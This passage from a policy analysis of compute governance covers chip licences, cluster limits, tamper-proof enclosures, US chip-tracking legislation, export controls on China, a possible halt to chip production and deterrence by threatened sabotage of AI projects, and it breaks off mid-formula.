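A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but whoever has it can keep using it. A renewable licence would prevent that. The chip's firmware would hold the public key of a licensing authority, which would regularly sign a message naming the chip and giving a new expiry date. If no valid message arrived in time, the chip would slow down or stop. Each message would carry a serial number so that the owner could not reuse an old one, and the chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

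An owner could block a remote "off" command by unplugging the network cable, but an unplugged chip that needs regular licences would stop when its current one expired. Licensing would therefore help if a government expelled the inspectors and openly broke MIRI's draft treaty, because its chips would stop without anybody having to attack them.

The government could still do a lot of training before the licences ran out. An H100 that is busy 40% of the time performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so *N* chips with licences lasting *T* seconds can perform

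4 × 10¹⁴ × *N* × *T*

operations before they stop. The table gives the results for a government that renews every licence just before it breaks the agreement.

| Length of licence | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²² FLOP | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
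| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

With weekly licences, a government with a million chips could train a model using about twelve times the computing power usually estimated for GPT-4, or 240 times MIRI's ceiling, before they expired. To keep the model below the ceiling, the licences would have to last less than 42 minutes. An hour-long fault at the licensing authority would then shut down every permitted AI service in the country. Licences lasting a few days would be more practical, but they would limit the damage from a violation rather than prevent it.

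Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted American regulators to stop chips from booting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. This would be more complex than checking chips' locations, according to an excerpt of the report on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, but Foster thought it was time to discuss both with manufacturers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and that a chip would have to show its licence before it could connect.

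### Limits on links between chips

Licences would leave less room for violations if the chips could not easily work together. Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips by controlling a data centre's cables, or the chips could enforce the limit themselves. Each chip would receive a signed list of the other chips in its group. It would encrypt its high-speed traffic so that only those chips could read it, and communicate with all others through a much slower connection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines this method, called encrypted cluster formation, along with a way to adapt the network hardware that already connects the chips.

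The right size for a group of chips depends on what people are still allowed to do. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least 13 of them. A limit of eight chips would therefore prevent people from running some existing large models. A group of 16 could run them and would take about five years to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A group of 128 could serve more users efficiently but would reach the ceiling in seven and a half months. Faster chips would shorten both times, so a lasting rule would have to limit the group's total speed rather than the number of chips.

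An authority could relax the limit for a particular project by signing a longer list, and the chips would go back to small groups when that list expired. This makes the control more selective than a licence that turns a chip on or off. But like limits on a data centre's cables, it will become less effective as developers get better at training models over slow connections.

### A sealed processor that enforces the rules

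The designs so far each enforce one fixed rule. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, would let the parties choose the rules and change them later. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip, its memory and a smaller "guarantee processor". One guarantee processor could also manage several AI chips in the same enclosure.

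The guarantee processor can encrypt and sign data from the AI chip, so it can produce signed statements about the chip's work that outsiders can check without seeing the work. It could also block anything that breaks the rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a wipe of the secrets on both chips, including the private key needed to sign believable statements. The designers could also have the enclosure blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, which would ruin it permanently.

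To enforce a training cap, for instance, each guarantee processor could count its chip's operations and sign the result. The enclosures working on a job would add up their counts over encrypted links and stop when the total reached the cap. Inspectors would receive a signed total but none of the code or data needed to re-run the job.

Counting the computation used to train a model is difficult because a developer could stop halfway, save the model and declare the second half a new job. The guarantee processor would have to attach a signed record of past training to each saved model and add new work to that total. It would also need a rule for existing models, which have no such record. Treating them as untrained would let a developer improve one well beyond MIRI's separate limit on post-training, but refusing to load them would take away tools that people are supposed to keep.

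Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to build such a system. Designers could integrate it into new chips, retrofit hardware to existing ones, or change only firmware or software. Software would be the quickest to introduce but is the easiest for an owner to alter. An integrated design could be much more secure but would be available only in new chips. Petrie and Aarne also describe an "interlock", a component on the chip's data path that lets the guarantee processor monitor or block the data passing through.

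### Disabling chips without destroying them

A licence or a FlexHEG rule could achieve much of what Yudkowsky wanted from melting GPUs, with far less damage. An authority could shut down one data centre and leave its neighbours running. It could also slow the chips instead of stopping them, and if it had made a mistake, the owner could resume work within hours. The chips would keep most of their value and could be used for large-scale training again if researchers solved alignment. The fuses in the FlexHEG design are an exception, because they would permanently disable a chip even if a faulty sensor or a hacker set them off.

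The disadvantage is that whoever decides which chips receive licences can cut off a competitor, a political opponent or an enemy's economy, possibly in secret. If the chips obeyed a universal "off" command, a hacker who stole its key could also stop all of them at once. Expiring licences are somewhat safer. A hacker who stole the signing key could keep forbidden chips running, but to cause an outage an attacker would have to disrupt the licensing service until the licences ran out.

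Nvidia rejects the whole approach in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. The company points out that its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and argues that a built-in way to disable them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. It also argues that good security uses several layers so that no single failure can shut down a system, and that a kill switch deliberately creates a single point of failure.

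NVIDIA also cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls but let the government obtain the keys, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze described in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This flaw is better evidence that owners will get around such controls than that hackers will take them over.

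Supporters of on-chip controls can reply that a treaty could limit the controls to chips in large data centres, leaving medical scanners and cars unaffected. The controls also need not be secret, and Nvidia's article is mostly about switches that work without the user's knowledge and consent. But even openly disclosed controls would still be a single point of failure, and hospitals and airports also depend on data centres.

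The authority could divide its keys among several holders, so that a chip would need signatures from, say, three of five. No single thief or government could then issue a licence, and blocking one would take three refusals. But the United States and China could not easily share power this way in an agreement between them. Requiring both signatures would let each country shut down the other's AI industry, while accepting either signature would leave neither able to restrain the other. Adding neutral keyholders would give them the deciding votes, which both countries would be reluctant to accept.

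China would probably object to a kill switch that only Americans controlled, since suspicion of one has already caused a dispute. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia and demanded documents about a supposed backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote the article against kill switches in response. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the article as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public. If a treaty relied on a kill switch, Chinese engineers would need to inspect its design and code, and Chinese officials would need a share of the keys.

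### What Nvidia and Congress have done

Nvidia accepts software that monitors chips with their owners' consent. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which tracks the health of a customer's GPUs. The program can also estimate their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Converge Digest notes that its code is open to inspection and that it can only read information, so it cannot switch the GPUs off.

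On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would make the voluntary program compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. These companies will use it to show American officials that their chips are where they should be. Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA gave no starting date and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused.

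Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 GPUs, or about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia supports signed reports only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On older chips, officials would have to trust the owner's software more. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators that the program helps detect smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

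The US Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). By 9 December the House had included it in its final version of the bill. Congress was likely to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

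The Chip Security Act is weaker than its name suggests. According to Faisal, it would have the Commerce Department require exporters to either track the location of their advanced AI chips or monitor inventories of them. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted landmark servers, periodic on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that controlled the chips. Regulators could therefore enforce such a law largely through paperwork. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the bill as introduced in the Senate gave exporters 180 days to add location verification and required them to report diversion or tampering, with stronger protections to follow.

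The chip industry has given mixed signals about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, Newsroom America reports.

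Trade groups also want proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that nobody can provide such proof until companies deploy the technology. This is a reasonable answer for location reporting, because a mistaken report would lead to an investigation, but it would be a poor argument for introducing untested licences worldwide, because a fault could stop the chips.

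The Act's supporters mostly want to keep American chips away from China and do not aim to slow AI development in general. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that reliable tracking would let American companies export more chips, since officials would worry less about where the chips ended up. If so, the Act could speed up the race for computing power. The Act also does not apply to chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. A treaty would need the same technology in those chips too.

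### Owners who tamper

Every on-chip control has to withstand an owner who may have months to take the chip apart. Nvidia has already struggled with this. In 2021 it tried to make one of its gaming cards, the RTX 3060, less attractive to cryptocurrency miners by halving its Ethereum mining speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit. By May 2022 the mining company NiceHash was offering a program that removed it from most of the cards that had it. Nvidia had not sealed those cards against tampering, but the case shows how quickly one software flaw can disable a control across a whole product line.

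Physical attacks have also succeeded against stronger protection. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's main processor and its memory and records the traffic. They used it to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are running in a protected state. With those keys, they could also defeat the protection that Nvidia's GPUs offer in such servers. A chip owner could similarly put a stolen location key in a small computer near the landmark server while the real chip worked in another country.

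FlexHEG is designed to counter this attack by enclosing the memory as well as the processors. An attacker would have to get through the enclosure without setting off the sensors. They would also have to repeat the work for every chip, because each has its own key, so breaking into ten chips would be of little use to somebody who needed 10,000. The separate keys would not provide this protection if all the chips ran the same faulty firmware, as they probably would.

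How strong the protection must be depends on the opponent. In a letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, backers of the Chip Security Act concede that "no tool is foolproof", but a tool that only makes smuggling slower and more expensive would still help them. Under a treaty, the suspected cheat could be the American or Chinese government, each of which employs some of the world's best hardware specialists. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the enclosures from time to time, which would still be better than having them live at the data centre and watch every job.

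### Chips without the controls

New controls don't restrict old chips unless the chips' owners cooperate. Suppose every AI chip made since January 2026 had contained perfect controls, and the world's stock kept growing 3.3 times a year. The 20 million H100-equivalents that already existed would fall to 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two, but their number would not change. Someone who gathered 1% of them in one place could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months.

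The most secure controls do not exist yet. Designing a new chip and bringing it into mass production usually takes several years, and the designers of a tamper-proof enclosure would also have to let outside experts attack it, then fix any weaknesses the experts found. Meanwhile, the stock of chips without the controls would keep growing, so work on the hardware would have to begin well before governments agreed on a treaty that relied on it.

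Proponents suggest starting with what existing chips can do. Manufacturers could first add location checks through firmware, then fit enclosures around chips in registered data centres, and finally build the controls into new designs. Inspectors would have to oversee the retrofitting, and owners would have to take machines out of service during the work. For chips that were not retrofitted, governments would have to rely on inspection or order the owners to dismantle them.

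Countries that make their own chips could leave the controls out. American law can require Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI chips, to install them, but it cannot require Huawei to do so. If only American chips had licences that the US government could refuse to renew, foreign buyers would have a good reason to choose Chinese chips, even slower ones. China would have to fit its own chips with the same controls, or the coalition would have to prevent anyone from making large numbers of chips without them.

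## Export controls and limits on chip production

A coalition that wanted to prevent anyone from making uncontrolled chips would have a large advantage, because a handful of companies, nearly all in places friendly to the United States, carry out the hardest steps in making AI chips. The United States has used that position against China since October 2022. It wanted to stay ahead of China, not to slow AI down, but its controls are the longest real test of limiting a rival's computing power without destroying chips.

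### The narrow points in the supply chain

An AI chip begins as a design, and American companies lead this step. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all design AI chips, using specialised software that comes mostly from American firms. China has capable designers too, led by Huawei. In a December 2025 briefing, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, Chris McGuire compared the published plans of Huawei and Nvidia. McGuire expected Huawei to need until 2028 to field a chip as good as the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. Huawei has since brought parts of its plan forward, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

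A factory prints the design onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until about 2019. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The official goal was to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would come later.

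TSMC uses ASML's EUV machines to make most of the world's AI chips. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has only older machines. It can still print fairly fine patterns by exposing each layer several times, but this is slow and spoils more chips. To match TSMC, SMIC would need EUV machines and then several years of practice with them.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it running. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, notes that Chinese manufacturers have made advances in this memory but still cannot supply what Huawei needs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the figure could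 be around 1% by 2028.

Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips. China already has large packaging companies, so it could probably develop its own substitute for this step sooner than for the others.

### From a ban to a licence

President Biden's staff spent two years preparing the first controls, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). They expected to have to force allies to comply and knew Nvidia might lose sales. From October 2022, companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make advanced ones, and officials would normally refuse it. The rules also cover chips from Taiwan, because American law applies to foreign products that depend on American technology or software.

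Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just below the export limits. When the US government tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed another such chip, the H20. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found silicon that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese customer. The US government then told chip factories to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they had good evidence otherwise.

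In August 2025 Donald Trump's government let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of weaker AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, as Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction*. Several former officials had already objected in an open letter, and Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) pointed out that a levy would not address their security concerns. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, with the government taking 25%. McGuire described the H200 as six times better than the best chip then available to China. Rush Doshi, another speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, said China had given nothing in exchange, since Trump and Xi had settled their trade dispute weeks earlier.

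Few of these chips reached mainland China. Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, each with a limit of 75,000 H200s according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the limit at 100,000 and adds that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August.

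Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. These had more than half as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI could attribute to Chinese owners at the end of 2025. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping and had no plans to resume. The Chinese government had therefore done more than the American government to keep licensed H200s out of China.

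### The November 2026 rule

While those chips sat in storage, Chinese companies could still rent better ones in other countries. The US government closed much of this gap on 19 November with a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau runs the Commerce Department's export controls.

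Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the limit is

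12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 38 days to reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but more than a century to finish a run of 10²⁷. The rule is therefore much too loose to enforce a treaty like MIRI's, though it would prevent a Chinese company from renting a cluster for one of the largest training runs. Linked data centres count together, but a company might still try to rent just under the limit in several unlinked ones and train across them. Distributed training weakens a limit on clusters in the same way.

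Suppliers must also get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is exempt as an American-owned company. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

### What China has despite the controls

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that this share had fallen over time. It also estimates that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, based on where the chips went instead of who bought them. By either estimate, China has far less computing power than its place in AI research would suggest.

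China's own factories have not made up the difference. Somala and Bye calculate that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, which makes fewer and slower chips. Huawei is trying to compensate by connecting many more chips into one system, which uses more electricity, but China has plenty. Huawei's Horinger data centre has up to 286 megawatts available for AI computing. Even so, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect it to remain far behind SpaceX's Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

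Smugglers have supplied some of the shortfall. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If a server with eight H100s cost $300,000, $3 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. The gap is not proof, because customs records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling. But Malaysia is only one possible smuggling route.

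Enforcement has been slow even where officials had a suspect. Inquisitr's *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO* (2026) reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department barred Megaspeed, a Singapore company, from buying sensitive American technology without a licence. Megaspeed had been under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites press reports that the department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department, and had delayed the blacklisting for months although the Treasury secretary wanted it.

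Bresnick notes that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on American chips outside China. According to the May 2026 essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud providers do not publish how much computing power China rents, and apparently do not tell the US government either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials need a rule requiring providers to identify their customers. Without one, an estimate based on chip ownership could greatly understate the computing power Chinese developers can use.

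Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than Chinese hardware does. McGuire put the models "several months behind" in December 2025. The controls may still have prevented China from catching up or taking the lead. But Yudkowsky's test for a pivotal act was whether it would stop every other AGI project for a year or more, and more than three years of controls had not come close to doing that.

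A company needs only a small part of its country's chips to train one excellent model, and renting, smuggling and better algorithms can help make up for a shortage. A shortage does more damage when millions of people want to use the model. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions in 2026 when its servers were close to capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Export controls may therefore restrict the commercial use of Chinese AI more than the research that worries Yudkowsky.

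### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Recent sales figures seem to support this. *1‑Quarter Shift* (AdValorem, 2026) cites industry figures showing that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up 86% on a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% and its market share dropped to 34%. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports that some analysts expect Chinese chips to reach that share eventually.

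Export controls plausibly helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them money and demanding customers. Alibaba and Tencent would rather have bought Nvidia's chips, which were faster and came with better software, but when they could not, they had to buy from Chinese suppliers.

Market share is a poor guide to computing power. It counts a weak chip the same as a strong one, and Huawei's share rises when Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei makes no more chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had passed half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models.

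Defenders of controls reply that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency anyway. Bresnick points out that China's leaders identified reliance on foreign chips as a weakness more than a decade ago and have since spent heavily to replace them. They recently told data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools domestically. Bresnick concludes that strict controls would now do little to strengthen this effort but would slow China's AI development. Michael Horowitz told the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that, over twenty or thirty years, selling into China had not driven out Chinese competitors in any other kind of product.

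Beijing's refusal of the H200s in Hong Kong is strong evidence against Huang's view, because those chips were supposed to keep China dependent. It is weaker evidence about whether the controls sped up China's self-sufficiency, because Beijing might have accepted the chips if it had never lost access to Nvidia's.

The case for export controls is much stronger for chipmaking equipment and memory than for finished chips. Huawei's main difficulty is producing enough good chips, not finding buyers. Refusing to sell H200s to China gives Huawei more customers, while denying its suppliers EUV machines and foreign memory limits how many of those customers it can serve.

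Rhodium Group estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030 under two policies. The looser policy lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The tighter one restricts renting, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
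|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Tighter controls | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |

If Chinese production would grow at the same speed under either policy, tightening the controls widens the American lead whether that growth is slow or fast. But if Huang is right that production would grow quickly only under tighter controls, the United States would have five times as much computing power as China under either policy, and tightening would have gained it nothing by 2030. Bresnick's evidence makes that outcome less likely, though the estimates do not rule it out.

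### Stopping production by agreement

Export controls do not reduce the number of chips in the world. TSMC and the memory companies cannot make enough to meet demand, so a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling to China goes to another buyer. Doshi argued against the H200 sales because every chip sold to China is potentially one fewer for American companies. The failure to reduce the total is a serious limitation for anyone who worries about superintelligence wherever it is built.

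Denying chips to a rival can intensify the race. Chinese leaders who see the United States trying to keep them behind have more reason to spend whatever it takes, and Creative Strategies thinks they already accept slower chips and higher power use in return for control. Americans who expect their advantage to fade have a reason to hurry while they still have it. However, Rhodium Group describes an opposing argument that it associates with Anthropic and many who favour a hard line on China. If advanced AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if something also slows China. On that view, the controls would give American companies time to be cautious, but the export rules don't require them to use it that way.

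An agreed stop would bind everybody. Governments would forbid the manufacture of new AI chips and leave existing ones in use. If the world's stock would otherwise have multiplied by *g* each year, then after *t* years the frozen stock would be

1 ÷ *g*ᵗ

of what people would have had. With a stock that doubled every year, a stop would leave half the expected computing power after one year and a quarter after two. The real stock has been growing faster than that, by about 3.3 times a year according to Emberson. The table shows the effect of a stop that began at the end of 2025, when the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents and had added 13 million during the year.

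| What would have happened without the stop | Share of expected stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production stays at its 2025 level | 61% | 43% | 34% |
| The stock doubles every year | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Production grows 2.5 times a year | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| The stock grows 3.3 times a year | 30% | 9% | 3% |

The production growth rate comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Neither trend can continue forever, so each row is less certain than the one above it.

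Every row of the table leaves all 20 million existing H100-equivalents in place. Even after a production stop, a developer with the chips OpenAI was using in December 2025 could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 days, and several companies could pool their chips for a larger run. A production stop would therefore prevent future growth in computing power but could not replace a cap on training. Its advantage over bombing the factories is that governments could lift it without rebuilding anything, provided the staff and suppliers had not gone elsewhere.

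The narrow supply chain would make a stop fairly easy to check. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes the world will have around 700 EUV machines by 2031, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. The machines also need regular servicing from ASML. But China's AI chips come from older machines, which are far more numerous and also make ordinary chips, so inspectors would have to enter Chinese factories too.

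A halt in chip production that didn't include China would fail, but slowly. If Nvidia makes about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as recent growth suggests, Huawei would make fewer than 800,000. At that rate, Huawei would need decades to match the chips everyone else already has. But two or three years of its production could equip a developer as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025.

### Who else would lose

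The same factories make the processors in phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Europe 2031 cautiously assumes that half of all EUV capacity could go to AI chips. If that were right, closing every EUV line would stop as much production of other chips as of AI chips, and leave hospitals, carmakers and phone companies competing for older chips.

A narrower ban would do much less harm. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which phones and laptops don't use in the same form. Governments could halt production of both and let the factories use the spare capacity for other products, which might become cheaper. The ban would still hurt some scientists, since supercomputers for weather and drug research use the same memory. Manufacturers could build AI machines from ordinary graphics cards, though less efficiently, so inspectors would have to watch for large orders of those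 cards.

A ban would benefit anyone who already owned AI chips, because nobody could buy new ones. The five American companies that held 71% of the world's AI compute could charge more to rent it out, and countries and universities that had not yet bought chips would depend on these companies. Export controls have a similar but milder effect. Under the November rule, a Brazilian or Malaysian company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can buy without one.

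### Throttling as a bargaining threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries to slow down. They published the proposal in October, soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for the leading companies to slow down.

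A threat of this kind works only if China would be better off agreeing than refusing. Washington must be able to cause real harm, and China must believe both that Washington will do so if China refuses and that it will hold back if China agrees. Present policy makes the promise to hold back hard to believe. Washington asked for no slowdown in return when it restricted China's access to rented chips with the November rule, and it had asked for nothing when it gave China an earlier concession with the H200 approval. If Chinese leaders expect new restrictions whatever they do, they have no reason to make concessions in exchange for relief.

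Washington could repair this by offering to relax specific controls in exchange for specific limits on training, but it would need to choose controls that China cares about. Threatening to withhold H200s would achieve little while Beijing is rejecting them, but Chinese companies clearly want rented computing power, and Huawei needs foreign memory. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise American computing power in 2027 from 6 times China's to 12 times. The threat would lose much of its force by 2030 if Chinese production grew quickly, so there is reason to bargain soon.

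China can also retaliate. When American tariffs rose steeply in 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. According to Doshi, Washington backed down in April and again in the autumn. Burnham (2025), in *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength*, sees the H200 decision as also a result of that pressure. In November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest controls, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month. Throttling could easily become a contest over which economy can bear more damage, and both governments could lose sight of AI safety.

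If the United States rewarded China for agreeing to a slowdown by selling it more chips, and the deal later collapsed, China could race faster than before. Renting China computing power would be safer. Jessica Brandt, who recommended this at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, pointed out that the supplier can cut off access at any time and can renegotiate whenever a contract ends. Because the supplier keeps that control, China might not see rented access as much of a reward.

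Goldstein and Salib's warning about second place also affects what the two countries could agree to. Stopping chip production would freeze the present distribution, in which the United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, so Chinese leaders would have little reason to agree. A low ceiling on training would treat the two countries more equally, because any country with a thousand H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and American developers could not use their additional chips to train a larger model. They could still serve more customers and run more experiments below the ceiling. Beijing has so far shown little interest in either arrangement, and according to Stan it dismissed the AI companies' call for a slowdown as fearmongering.

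## Deterrence by threatened sabotage of AI projects

The United States and China might restrain each other without a signed agreement if each threatened to sabotage any project likely to give the other sole control of a superintelligence. Neither would then expect to finish such a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out this idea under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

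### How a threat could stop a race

Hendrycks and his co-authors first consider how China or Russia would view an American superintelligence. The Americans might use it to develop weapons that nobody else could resist, or they might lose control of it and endanger everybody. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a rival to act before the Americans finish, because it would see either outcome as a threat to its survival. They predict that states will threaten one another's projects in any case, and they recommend that governments make these threats more orderly.

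A government would start with espionage to learn what its rival was building. If it was alarmed, it could covertly degrade a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly would give the rival several chances to back down.

Several measures are meant to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other in advance what would alarm them and how they might respond. Developers would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. Inspections and location checks on chips would gradually replace some of the spying.

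The threat could work without anybody carrying it out, because a government that expects to lose its project has less reason to start it. Suppose finishing first is worth *G*, the attempt costs *C*, and sabotage has a chance *s* of stopping the project and doing further damage worth *L*. The attempt is worth making only if

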